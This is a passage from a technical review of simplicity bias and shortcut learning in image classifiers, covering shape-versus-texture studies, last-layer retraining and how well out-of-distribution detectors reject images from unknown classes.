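The gradients in the proof explain this. If a neuron gives the slab cue no weight, positive examples with $x_2 = +1$ and $x_2 = -1$ push that weight equally hard in opposite directions. The two kinds are equally likely, and negative examples don't push the weight because their $x_2$ is 0, so on average it doesn't change. All the examples that activate the neuron push the weight on the linear cue in the same direction, so it grows steadily until the linear cue alone has brought the margins close to 1, which leaves almost no loss to reduce.

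In this dataset, the linear cue separates the classes by a margin of 2 and the slab cue by a margin of 1, so the simple cue is also the stronger one. Shah and colleagues say that the result still holds when the linear cue has a much smaller margin than the slab cue.

### The randomisation test

To find out which cue a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle one cue across the test examples. For the stacked images the test goes like this:

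1. Keep every photograph and its label, but replace the digit above it with the digit from a randomly chosen image. The digit now has nothing to do with the label.
2. Measure the accuracy. If it falls to 0.50, the network was getting nothing useful from the photographs.
3. Put the digits back, shuffle the photographs instead, and measure again. If the accuracy stays put, the network doesn't need the photographs.

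A network that used both cues would give a different pattern. For example, a network that guessed whenever the cues disagreed would score about 75% after the digits are shuffled, because half of the images would still have the right digit by chance.

Accuracy can miss a loss of confidence that isn't large enough to change any labels. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the logits before and after shuffling, along with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.5 for guessing when the two classes are equally common. These are the areas they found for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the artificial data and four standard image networks on the stacked images:

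| Training data | Simple cue shuffled | Complex cues shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear cue and five-slab cues | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab cue and seven-slab cues | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest cue available, even when the data contained 249 complex cues and only one simple one. They ignored five-slab cues when there was a linear cue but relied on a five-slab cue when the alternatives had seven slabs, so what matters is how simple a cue is compared with the others. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the networks learned the complex cues with 100% accuracy.

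Other optimisers, dropout, weight decay and several common activation functions did not help either. The activation functions that shifted the preference in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* were learned for that purpose. Starting from a network that already relied on slab cues helped somewhat, because the trained network kept part of that reliance.

### When the simple cue predicts less well

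In another experiment, the linear cue carried no information for 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could be right at most 95% of the time. The seven-slab cues still predicted the label perfectly, but fully connected networks reached only 94–95% on test data, and shuffling the linear cue lowered their score to 0.50. Shah and colleagues had picked the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation.

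This result could be consistent with Marty and colleagues' proposal that networks behave like the shortest description of the data. Switching from the linear cue to a slab cue would save 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. If a seven-slab cue takes over 4,000 more bits to describe than the linear cue, the linear cue still gives the shorter total description.

Combining networks into an ensemble doesn't always improve accuracy. When the linear cue was uninformative for half of the examples, single networks had a test accuracy of 75%, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten networks, because all the members relied on the same cue and made the same mistakes. On data with only five-slab cues, different networks relied on different cues, and an ensemble of ten was about 20 percentage points more accurate than a single network. An ensemble whose members all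 rely on one cue is also of little use for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because the members will make the same prediction for an unfamiliar input that contains the cue.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause errors, didn't broaden the choice of cues either. It raised accuracy on altered stacked images from about zero to 98–99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still didn't use the photographs. (Their table lists accuracies of about 0.50 under a heading for shuffled photographs, which would mean that the networks did use them, but the column probably shows results for shuffled digits.) On artificial data, networks became more robust by combining several simple cues. Training failed when the alterations were too large for simple cues to suffice.

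### Confidence when the cues disagree

The result closest to OOD detection is that shuffling the photographs barely changed the distribution of logits. About half of the shuffled images show a digit from one class above a vehicle from the other, yet the networks were as confident about a zero above a truck as about a zero above an automobile.

Shah and colleagues conclude that detectors based on logits or softmax probabilities may fail for this reason. This is plausible, but they didn't test a detector, and every photograph in the shuffled images still showed an automobile or a truck. A photograph of a new class, such as a frog, might change the logits in ways that another vehicle doesn't. The result also covers only the network's output, not its penultimate-layer features.

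### Which cues remain in the features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used the same decoding method as Tsoy and Konstantinov. They fitted a linear classifier to predict a cue, such as colour, from the network's activations.

Hermann and Lampinen made images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Even in an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. They then trained networks on images in which two cues both predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured the cue that had been easier to decode before training, so they favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In some layers of AlexNet, training made the other cue harder to decode, even though it also predicted the label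 perfectly.

When only one cue predicted the label, training partly suppressed the others, but they could still be decoded with better-than-chance accuracy. Making a second cue agree with the label more often did little to reduce its suppression until the agreement reached about 90%.

The ranking only partly fits the idea that networks prefer low-level cues. Colour and texture are both low-level, but colour came first and texture last. A patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell the textures apart, while the shapes filled up to 128 by 128 pixels, so the most local cue isn't always the easiest. The order may well be different for other images, and Hermann and Lampinen point to earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet prefer texture to shape.

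Hermann and Lampinen also tested two competing cues without using images. Each input was a string of 32 zeros and ones. Half of the string carried an easy cue that a single linear layer can read, and the other half carried a hard cue that requires an XOR computation. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard cue matched it 90% of the time.

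The hard cue could be decoded reliably only from networks that used it, and non-linear decoders did little better. The individual zeros and ones could still be decoded with around 80% accuracy, so the other networks retained information about the digits but hadn't computed the combination that mattered. The experiment used only 256 training examples, which favoured the easy cue.

### Birds on the wrong background

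Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks often learn the complex cue but give it too little weight. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto photographs of land or water, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 show a bird on the matching background and 240 show one on the wrong background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier is least accurate on.

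Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of this dataset and tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained without any mismatched images performed very poorly when the background was wrong. It recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed, so it must have learned features for them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a full image were close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background shifts the logits by about the same amount whichever bird is in front of it.

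This suggests a repair that takes little compute. One freezes the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background is equally common. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

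Waterbirds is a limited test of simplicity bias because the background isn't clearly a simpler cue than the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious cue. When bird and background matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, about as low as on the original task, because the network relied on the bird. The ResNet-50 had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds, so it may have learned its bird features before training on Waterbirds.

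### Absent or unused

Kirichenko and colleagues dealt with the pretraining problem by training a ResNet-20 from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the top digit always agreed with the label in training, worst-group accuracy on mismatched images was 0%, as expected from Shah and colleagues' results. Kirichenko and colleagues then tried to decode the bottom half from the frozen features.

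Features learned for one kind of image can happen to work for another, so successful decoding isn't enough to show that a network learned the complex cue. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone, then decoded the bottom half from those networks' features. The accuracy was 92.5% for sevens and nines, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles.

For sevens and nines, the networks trained on the full images reached about 99% accuracy, better than the control. For clothes and vehicles, they did only about as well as the control. Their features were therefore no better for telling cars from trucks than those of a network never trained on vehicles. The complex cue was nearly absent from these features, and retraining the last layer couldn't recover it. Tsoy and Konstantinov report a decoding accuracy of 45% for photographs in ten classes, each under a similar digit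 that always matched the class, but this figure is hard to interpret without such a control.

When the top digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training images instead of all of them, the bottom half became decodable almost as well as if a network had trained on it alone, even for vehicles. A few exceptions were enough to make the network learn the complex cue. This limits what we can conclude about ordinary classifiers from the experiments with perfect cues. Because the researchers control every cue, they can show that one causes the network's answer by shuffling it. But they also decide how often the simple cue fails, so their results can't show how common the effect is in photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues mention that most ImageNet butterflies appear with flowers, so some appear without them. But a combination of colours and textures might separate a handful of classes with hardly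 any exceptions.

Retraining the last layer also has limits in networks trained on photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues used a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the original textures. They measured how often a ResNet-50 classified images by shape when shape and texture indicated different classes. Training a new last layer on the altered images raised this rate from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Better use of the existing features therefore explains only a small part of the larger increase.

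### Many copies of the simple cue

Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They propose that a network learns both cues but stores the simple one many times. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell ones from fives on coloured backgrounds. Colour predicted the label less well than shape, yet 26 of the 32 features in the penultimate layer had a correlation of more than 90% with colour, and only 4 had that strong a correlation with shape.

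The last layer gives a cue more influence when the features contain more copies of it. Suppose two cues are equally good, and the features contain $d$ copies of one and a single copy of the other. Addepalli and colleagues show that the linear classifier with the largest margin gives every feature the same weight, $2/(d+1)$, so the copied cue has $d$ times as much total influence as the other. By the same calculation, 26 copies against 4 would give colour about 87% of the influence. This is the same preference for strong cues as in a linear classifier with two inputs, because a hundred copies of a cue have the same effect as one copy that is ten times as strong.

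Addepalli and colleagues counter this by retraining the last layer while also requiring that a second network can reconstruct all the features from the logits. Logits that reflect only colour would fail this requirement, because the second network couldn't reconstruct the shape features from them. Unlike Kirichenko and colleagues' fix, this method doesn't need a balanced set of images. Accuracy on digits with random background colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, so most of the errors remained.

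Larger networks show signs of a similar imbalance. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal et al., 2021) estimates that 14.1% of the dimensions in the last features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 encode shape and 40.2% encode texture. But these dimensions aren't necessarily copies of one another, and their number doesn't fully predict what a network does. VGG-16 had a slightly larger share of shape dimensions (15.3%) but followed shape less often than ResNet-50 when shape and texture conflicted (17.2% of the time, against 22.1%). Replication also can't explain the results on the stacked vehicles, where there was little sign of a learned complex cue for the last layer to neglect.

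### What a detector could recover

For OOD detection, it is much better for the penultimate features to contain a cue that the last layer ignores than to lack the cue entirely. A feature-based score could still detect the ignored cue, as with the seeds in the fruit classifier. If the features lack the cue, a detector would have to use earlier layers, which may retain more of the raw information.

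Copies also affect feature-based scores. If colour appears in 26 features and shape in 4, an ordinary distance between feature vectors will mostly measure colour. Hermann and Lampinen found something similar when they trained a network to predict both the easy and the hard cue. Its pattern of similarities between inputs closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy cue alone. The Mahalanobis score should be less affected, because scaling by the covariance treats nearly identical copies roughly as a single direction.

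Successful decoding doesn't guarantee successful detection of out-of-distribution inputs. The decoder learns from labelled examples which direction in the features to read, but a detector has to identify unusual values without labels showing which direction to check. These experiments also decode differences between known classes, and a feature that separates cars from trucks may have the same value for a frog as for a car.

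## Which cues classifiers trained on photographs use

In ordinary photographs, shape, texture and colour usually all indicate the same class, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of them a network uses. Researchers therefore alter the photographs and observe how the network's labels change. Most of this work is on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), such as AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the ResNets, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

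### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks and people classify objects by shape or by texture. They collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 everyday categories, such as cats, boats and clocks, and kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then made 1,280 hybrids with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the local patterns of another. One hybrid was a cat with elephant skin. Ten people saw each hybrid for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

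Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures don't describe current ones.

The shape bias score leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of them. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports that a ResNet-50 gave the shape label to 11.7% of the hybrids and the texture label to 48.4%, for a shape bias of 19.5%. The other 40% got some third label.

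Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%. On ordinary photographs, its top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class was among its top five guesses) was 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. So the architecture can learn to use shape when texture doesn't predict the class. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a network trained on ImageNet doesn't need to, because textures are good enough. This resembles the results on stacked images, but nobody designed ImageNet to make texture the simpler cue, and the test doesn't measure whether it is simpler.

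### How far small patches go

If local patterns are enough for ImageNet, a network that sees nothing else should still do well. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks, called BagNets. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that each feature vector depends only on a small square patch. The network computes class scores for each of the $N$ patches $x_p$ separately and averages them:

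$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\left(w_c \cdot h(x_p) + b_c\right)$$

The network averages evidence across image patches, so rearranging the patches doesn't change the result. Brendel and Bethge note that a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle, because the network can't detect whether a frame connects the wheels.

Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets, which classify images using small patches, with a full ResNet-50 on ImageNet. BagNets reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% with 9-by-9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-by-17 and 86.4% with 33-by-33, while the ResNet-50 reached 92.9%. A 9-by-9 patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image.

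These results show that local patterns are sufficient, but not whether ordinary networks use more. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that preserves local patterns and destroys the overall layout. VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of the scrambled images correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals. They also masked several parts of an image at once. When the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect on VGG-16's class score was close to the sum of the effects of masking each part alone, as it would be in a BagNet. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from this sum, so they combine information over longer distances.

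Local patterns include much more than texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. To identify the tench, a large fish, they often relied most on fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Relying on local patterns can also cause mistakes. Both a BagNet and VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith", apparently because the picture also contained pieces of cucumber with green, apple-like edges.

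### Cropping as a source of texture bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested whether CNNs are inherently biased toward texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using one or the other as the label. Their fairest comparison used large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter counted as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two differed only in size. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter than for the small ones.

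Random cropping, a routine step in training, caused part of the texture bias. Programmers usually show the network a random crop of each photograph, enlarged to full size. The crop may cover as little as 8% of the photograph's area. A small crop of a dog will contain fur but often no outline, so shape becomes a less reliable predictor. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%.

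Other changes had cumulative effects. ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 62.2% with distorted colours, blur, noise, crops of at least 64% of the image and longer training, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Hermann and colleagues found that the choice of architecture or training objective had only small effects by comparison.

Random cropping complicates the link between texture bias and simplicity bias. If random crops make texture a better predictor than shape, a network may prefer texture for that reason, even without a preference for simple cues. Hermann and colleagues found that the later layers of an ImageNet network contain more information about shape than the network's labels reflect. So networks learn shape but underuse it, just as networks in the Waterbirds experiments learn the birds' features but underuse them.

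### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the cue-conflict result itself. They point out that style transfer copies colours and bits of contour along with the texture, and that it alters the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills more of the image. Participants in the original study also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

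Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy is left. They convert the image to grey to remove colour, and use a smoothing filter that largely preserves edges to reduce texture. For shape, they cut the image into tiles and shuffle them. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the contours of parts. They tested twenty people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories. These are the percentages of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

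| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Breaking up local shape lowered the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than reducing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

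The table compares interventions of different strengths. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of an image's edge structure, while the smoothing filter leaves 52% of its fine texture. The shuffle could therefore reduce accuracy more even if the network relied on both cues equally. However, a stronger blur, which leaves 35% of the texture, gave similar patterns in their tests on other datasets. Shuffling also adds artificial seams. When Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8-by-8 shuffle onto intact images, the basic ResNet-50 kept only 54% of its accuracy. It kept 7% when the images were actually shuffled, so the seams explain a substantial part of the damage but not all of it.

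Texture also matters more in the full ImageNet task than in the smaller test. Across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. The smaller test used 800 photographs, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, and its 16 broad categories didn't require a network to tell one dog breed from another. In the full task, the ResNet-50 still depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes.

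The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3-by-3 shuffle, so the overall arrangement of an object mattered fairly little, as Geirhos and colleagues had claimed. The shuffling result also fits with the BagNets. Each tile in the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-by-33 patches lie inside a single tile. Shuffling these tiles would therefore ruin most of the evidence for a BagNet that classifies images from 33-by-33 patches without using overall shape. Burgert and colleagues' "local shape" and Brendel and Bethge's "local features" could largely be the same thing.

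### Why the two tests can disagree

Forced choice and suppression can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, even if both measurements are accurate. Suppose a network adds the evidence from shape and texture. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape contributes 3 to the logit for "cat", the fur contributes 2, and the highest logit among the other classes is 2.5.

- Without the fur, the logit for "cat" is 3 and the label is still right.
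- Without the shape, the logit is 2 and the label is wrong.

This network relies on shape according to the suppression test. If an elephant's skin covers both the cat and the background, texture contributes 4 to "elephant" instead of 2, while the cat's shape still contributes 3 to "cat". The network then labels the image "elephant", which is scored as a bias towards texture in the cue-conflict test.

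Forced choice measures which cue determines the label when two cues conflict, and the result depends on how much of each cue the image contains. Suppression measures whether the network can still classify correctly without a cue, which depends on the other cues available. If fur and shape were each enough to identify an animal, removing either one would cause no errors, and suppression would show no reliance on either.

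For detecting unfamiliar inputs, it matters whether a single cue is enough to make an image look familiar. Burgert and colleagues come closest to testing this by suppressing two cues at once, leaving only one. For ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost gone when only colour remained. So redness alone would rarely be enough for such a network, although it was enough for a classifier that only had to separate strawberries from limes.

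How much a classifier relies on each cue also depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on medical and aerial images. Most of the medical classifiers relied heavily on colour, while the aerial ones relied more on texture than classifiers of everyday objects did. Fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above, so texture is probably a sensible way to recognise them.

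### Training recipes, architecture and size

The table includes two versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture and 25.6 million weights each. The modern version was trained for much longer, with stronger alterations of its training images, and kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 28% for the basic version. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, since Burgert and colleagues mention that modern recipes include alterations that resemble shuffling, such as cutting out parts of an image.

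Vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into patches and use attention to learn which patches to relate to each other. The plain ViT in the table had nearly the same profile as the modern ResNet-50, although attention might be expected to increase the use of overall shape. DeiT, a transformer with a different training recipe, depended less on local shape than either. Hermann and colleagues had already found that replacing convolution with this kind of attention made little difference to texture bias.

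The network most similar to people was CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct the network towards meaning and away from low-level cues. They may be right, but the evidence is weak, because CLIP kept 76% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted and DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained without captions, kept 73%.

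None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale. The transformers have over three times as many weights as the ResNets, but they also differ in architecture and training. Even with an additional 300 million training images, EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Its training images had a higher resolution than those of the other networks, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

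### Simplicity bias in CLIP models

Shape and texture scores don't directly measure simplicity bias. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tried to measure it in CLIP models. They take two photographs from different classes and split each into coarse, medium and fine detail. Then they gradually replace, say, the fine detail of the first photograph with that of the second, keep the rest unchanged, and add up how much the logit moves along the way. Dividing by the difference between the two sets of detail gives a sensitivity $S$ for each level. Their measure of simplicity bias is

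$$\text{ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{coarse}}}{S_{\text{fine}}}$$

A high ratio means the network responds more to coarse detail, which is different from spectral bias. A network that recognised cats by their fur would get a low ratio and count as having a weak simplicity bias, even if fur were the easiest cue to learn. So we can't conclude from these results whether simplicity bias causes reliance on texture.

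After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50, 0.57 with a ResNet-101 and 3.18 with a vision transformer. The lower ratio for ResNet-101, the deeper of the two ResNets, doesn't mean that larger networks have a weaker bias. Before fine-tuning, its ratio was slightly higher than ResNet-50's (0.54 against 0.47, calculated from average sensitivities on five datasets).

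Chang and colleagues could raise the ratio by replacing the ResNets' ReLUs with smoother functions, or by scaling down certain weights in the transformer. The best setting depended on the task. The ResNets did best with a fairly strong bias on CIFAR-10 and two newer sets of similar photographs, and with a milder one on photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. On the CIFAR-10 group, the stronger bias raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. The transformer, which already had the highest ratio, did best on the animals with a weaker bias than it started with. Chang and colleagues speculate that CIFAR-10's tiny images hold most of their information in coarse detail, while wildlife photographs require finer detail.

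Stronger simplicity bias mostly hurt accuracy when images were deliberately altered to cause errors. Under one standard attack, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 41.2% with the ordinary ReLU to 26.6% with the setting that worked best for CIFAR-10. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks relying on simple cues are easy to attack, but the results on new photographs conflict with a general rule that less simplicity bias is better. Chang and colleagues call the tests on new photographs "out-of-distribution", but the photographs show known classes, and the tests still measure whether the label is correct.

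### When a simple cue is nearly good enough

A clear case of a simple cue crowding out others in real images comes from pathology. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s to recognise tumours in 9,639 small images of prostate tissue, each of which came in two versions. One was an ordinary colour image of tissue stained with the dyes pathologists use. The other was an infrared image of the same tissue, with ten channels that measure how strongly the tissue absorbs ten wavelengths and so carry detailed chemical information.

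The infrared classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.83 for telling tumours from other tissue, compared with 0.91 for classifiers trained on images of stained tissue. The infrared images contained the information needed to do better. When Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on the imitations reached 0.89.

Researchers altered one cue at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. For infrared images, colour (here meaning the balance between the ten channels) accounted for 79% of the change, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. For stained tissue, each cue accounted for more than a fifth.

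In a second, more direct test, Oh and colleagues replaced every pixel with the average of its whole image, which removes all spatial information, and trained the networks again. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on stained tissue but by less than half a point on infrared images. The network trained on full infrared images agreed with the one trained on averages 84% of the time, so it gained almost nothing on new patients from the tissue's structure.

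Oh and colleagues' explanation resembles gradient starvation. The average spectrum alone fits about 83% of the training images, so training does little to make the network learn anything more complicated. The colours of stained tissue predict tumours less well, so the network has to learn about structure. The single-channel results are consistent with this explanation, because the more useful a channel was without spatial information, the less a network trained on it responded to fine detail. Reducing the ten channels to three didn't help, so the number of channels was probably not the problem.

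The spectrum is a simple cue but not a spurious one, because tumours differ chemically from healthy tissue. Suppressing it would remove useful information, which may be why more than a dozen standard methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, including altering colours and giving difficult examples more weight, gained at most 4 percentage points.

The study's tissue came from only 14 patients, and experts labelled it using the stained images, which may favour classifiers trained on those images. Oh and colleagues also cite a study of infrared prostate images in which spatial context did help. That study labelled individual pixels, which gives a network many more examples to learn from.

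### A label is not a familiarity score

In one of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%, and a patch of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. It also classified a hybrid image, the cat with elephant skin, as "Indian elephant", with 63.9%, so texture determined the hybrid's label. But a detector with a threshold of 0.7 on the maximum softmax probability would have accepted both original images and rejected the hybrid.

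We can't tell from one example how often this happens, and none of these experiments was designed to find out. The hybrids combine known shapes with known textures, and the suppression tests use photographs of known classes. Oh and colleagues come somewhat closer. They tested eleven scores meant to flag unreliable predictions, including the Mahalanobis score, and all worked less well for the infrared classifiers. But every image showed one of the two kinds of tissue in the training data. A classifier might well label an unknown animal with elephant-like skin "elephant", but whether a detector would accept the image depends on the image's score, and testing that requires images of unknown classes.

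## Outside datasets that detectors accept

The simplest way to test a detector on unknown classes is to give it a dataset of them and count how many images it accepts. The count is often high. This can happen because the outside images carry cues of a known class, because the network classifies many known images with little confidence, or because the outside images actually show a known class.

### House numbers and other small images

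Early papers mostly trained networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and used the other CIFAR dataset, or the house numbers in SVHN, as outside data. Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022), in *XOOD*, list results for a DenseNet, a standard image network. They cover MSP, the full Mahalanobis method and ODIN, which is Liang and colleagues' method. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities and alters the image slightly before taking the highest one. These are the FPR95s:

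| Training data | Outside data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 60% | 14% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60% | 47% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 73% | 29% | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 83% | 92% |

With a CIFAR-10 network, MSP accepted house numbers as often as photographs from CIFAR-100, although people can easily tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 classes such as birds and ships. The Mahalanobis method caught most house numbers but accepted the great majority of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

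Researchers had tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis method on samples of the outside data. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) instead tuned them on CIFAR-10 images altered to cause errors. With this tuning, the Mahalanobis method accepted 27% of the house numbers with a ResNet-50 and 14% with a WideResNet, which has wider layers.

CIFAR-100 is a harder test partly because some of its classes resemble those of CIFAR-10. Berglind and colleagues note that it contains pickup trucks, buses and wolves, while CIFAR-10 contains trucks, cars and dogs. They argue that a network that rejected all three CIFAR-100 classes would generalise poorly. Kaur and colleagues say that the sea, road, bee and butterfly classes look like CIFAR-10's ships, automobiles and birds, and show four such images that the Mahalanobis method missed. The sea and road images may simply share a background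 with ships and cars.

Results also depend heavily on where the outside images come from. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 images from each of several sources, all from classes not in CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis method accepted 7% of the ImageNet photographs but 77% of assorted photographs from the internet. ODIN accepted 25% and 30%, respectively. Blurring the ImageNet photographs raised the Mahalanobis method's acceptance rate about fivefold, so the method had probably rejected the originals because of their fine detail rather than the objects they showed.

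Both pairs are still part of OpenOOD v1.5, which counts CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 network. Newer methods have improved much more on SVHN than on CIFAR-100. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues compared six scores on a ResNet-18 in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). Their own score, which combines information from several layers, had an AUROC of 0.990 on SVHN, compared with 0.915 for MSP. On CIFAR-100, all six scores were between 0.880 and 0.898. Yang and colleagues warn that results with such small images and so few classes can differ substantially from results in larger, more realistic settings.

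### Acceptance rates for ImageNet classifiers

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones. They used three outside datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures (photographs of patterns, such as stripes and honeycombs) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). The average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and also above 60% for energy, the highest logit and the entropy of the probabilities.

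Some of the networks started from CLIP models. With MSP, one of these, a large vision transformer, accepted 69% of ImageNet-OOD and 54% of Textures, compared with 77% and 66% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two networks also differ in size and architecture, so CLIP's training on captions may not be responsible for the lower rates.

A detector with an FPR95 of 66% accepts 66% of the outside images, but the network may be unsure about many of them, because the threshold has to let in 95% of the known images, including difficult ones. If 5% of ImageNet photographs have a top probability below 0.3, for example, the detector accepts every outside image with a top probability of 0.3 or more. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the network uncertain about the label. The AUROC for telling these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only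 about 0.6.

Yang and colleagues report figures that make it possible to estimate how much difficult known images matter. With MSP, a correctly classified ImageNet photograph had a probability of 0.869 of scoring as more familiar than a photograph from ImageNet-OOD. For a misclassified one, the probability was only 0.547. The overall AUROC is an average of the two, weighted by the network's accuracy $a$:

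$$\text{AUROC} = 0.869\,a + 0.547\,(1-a)$$

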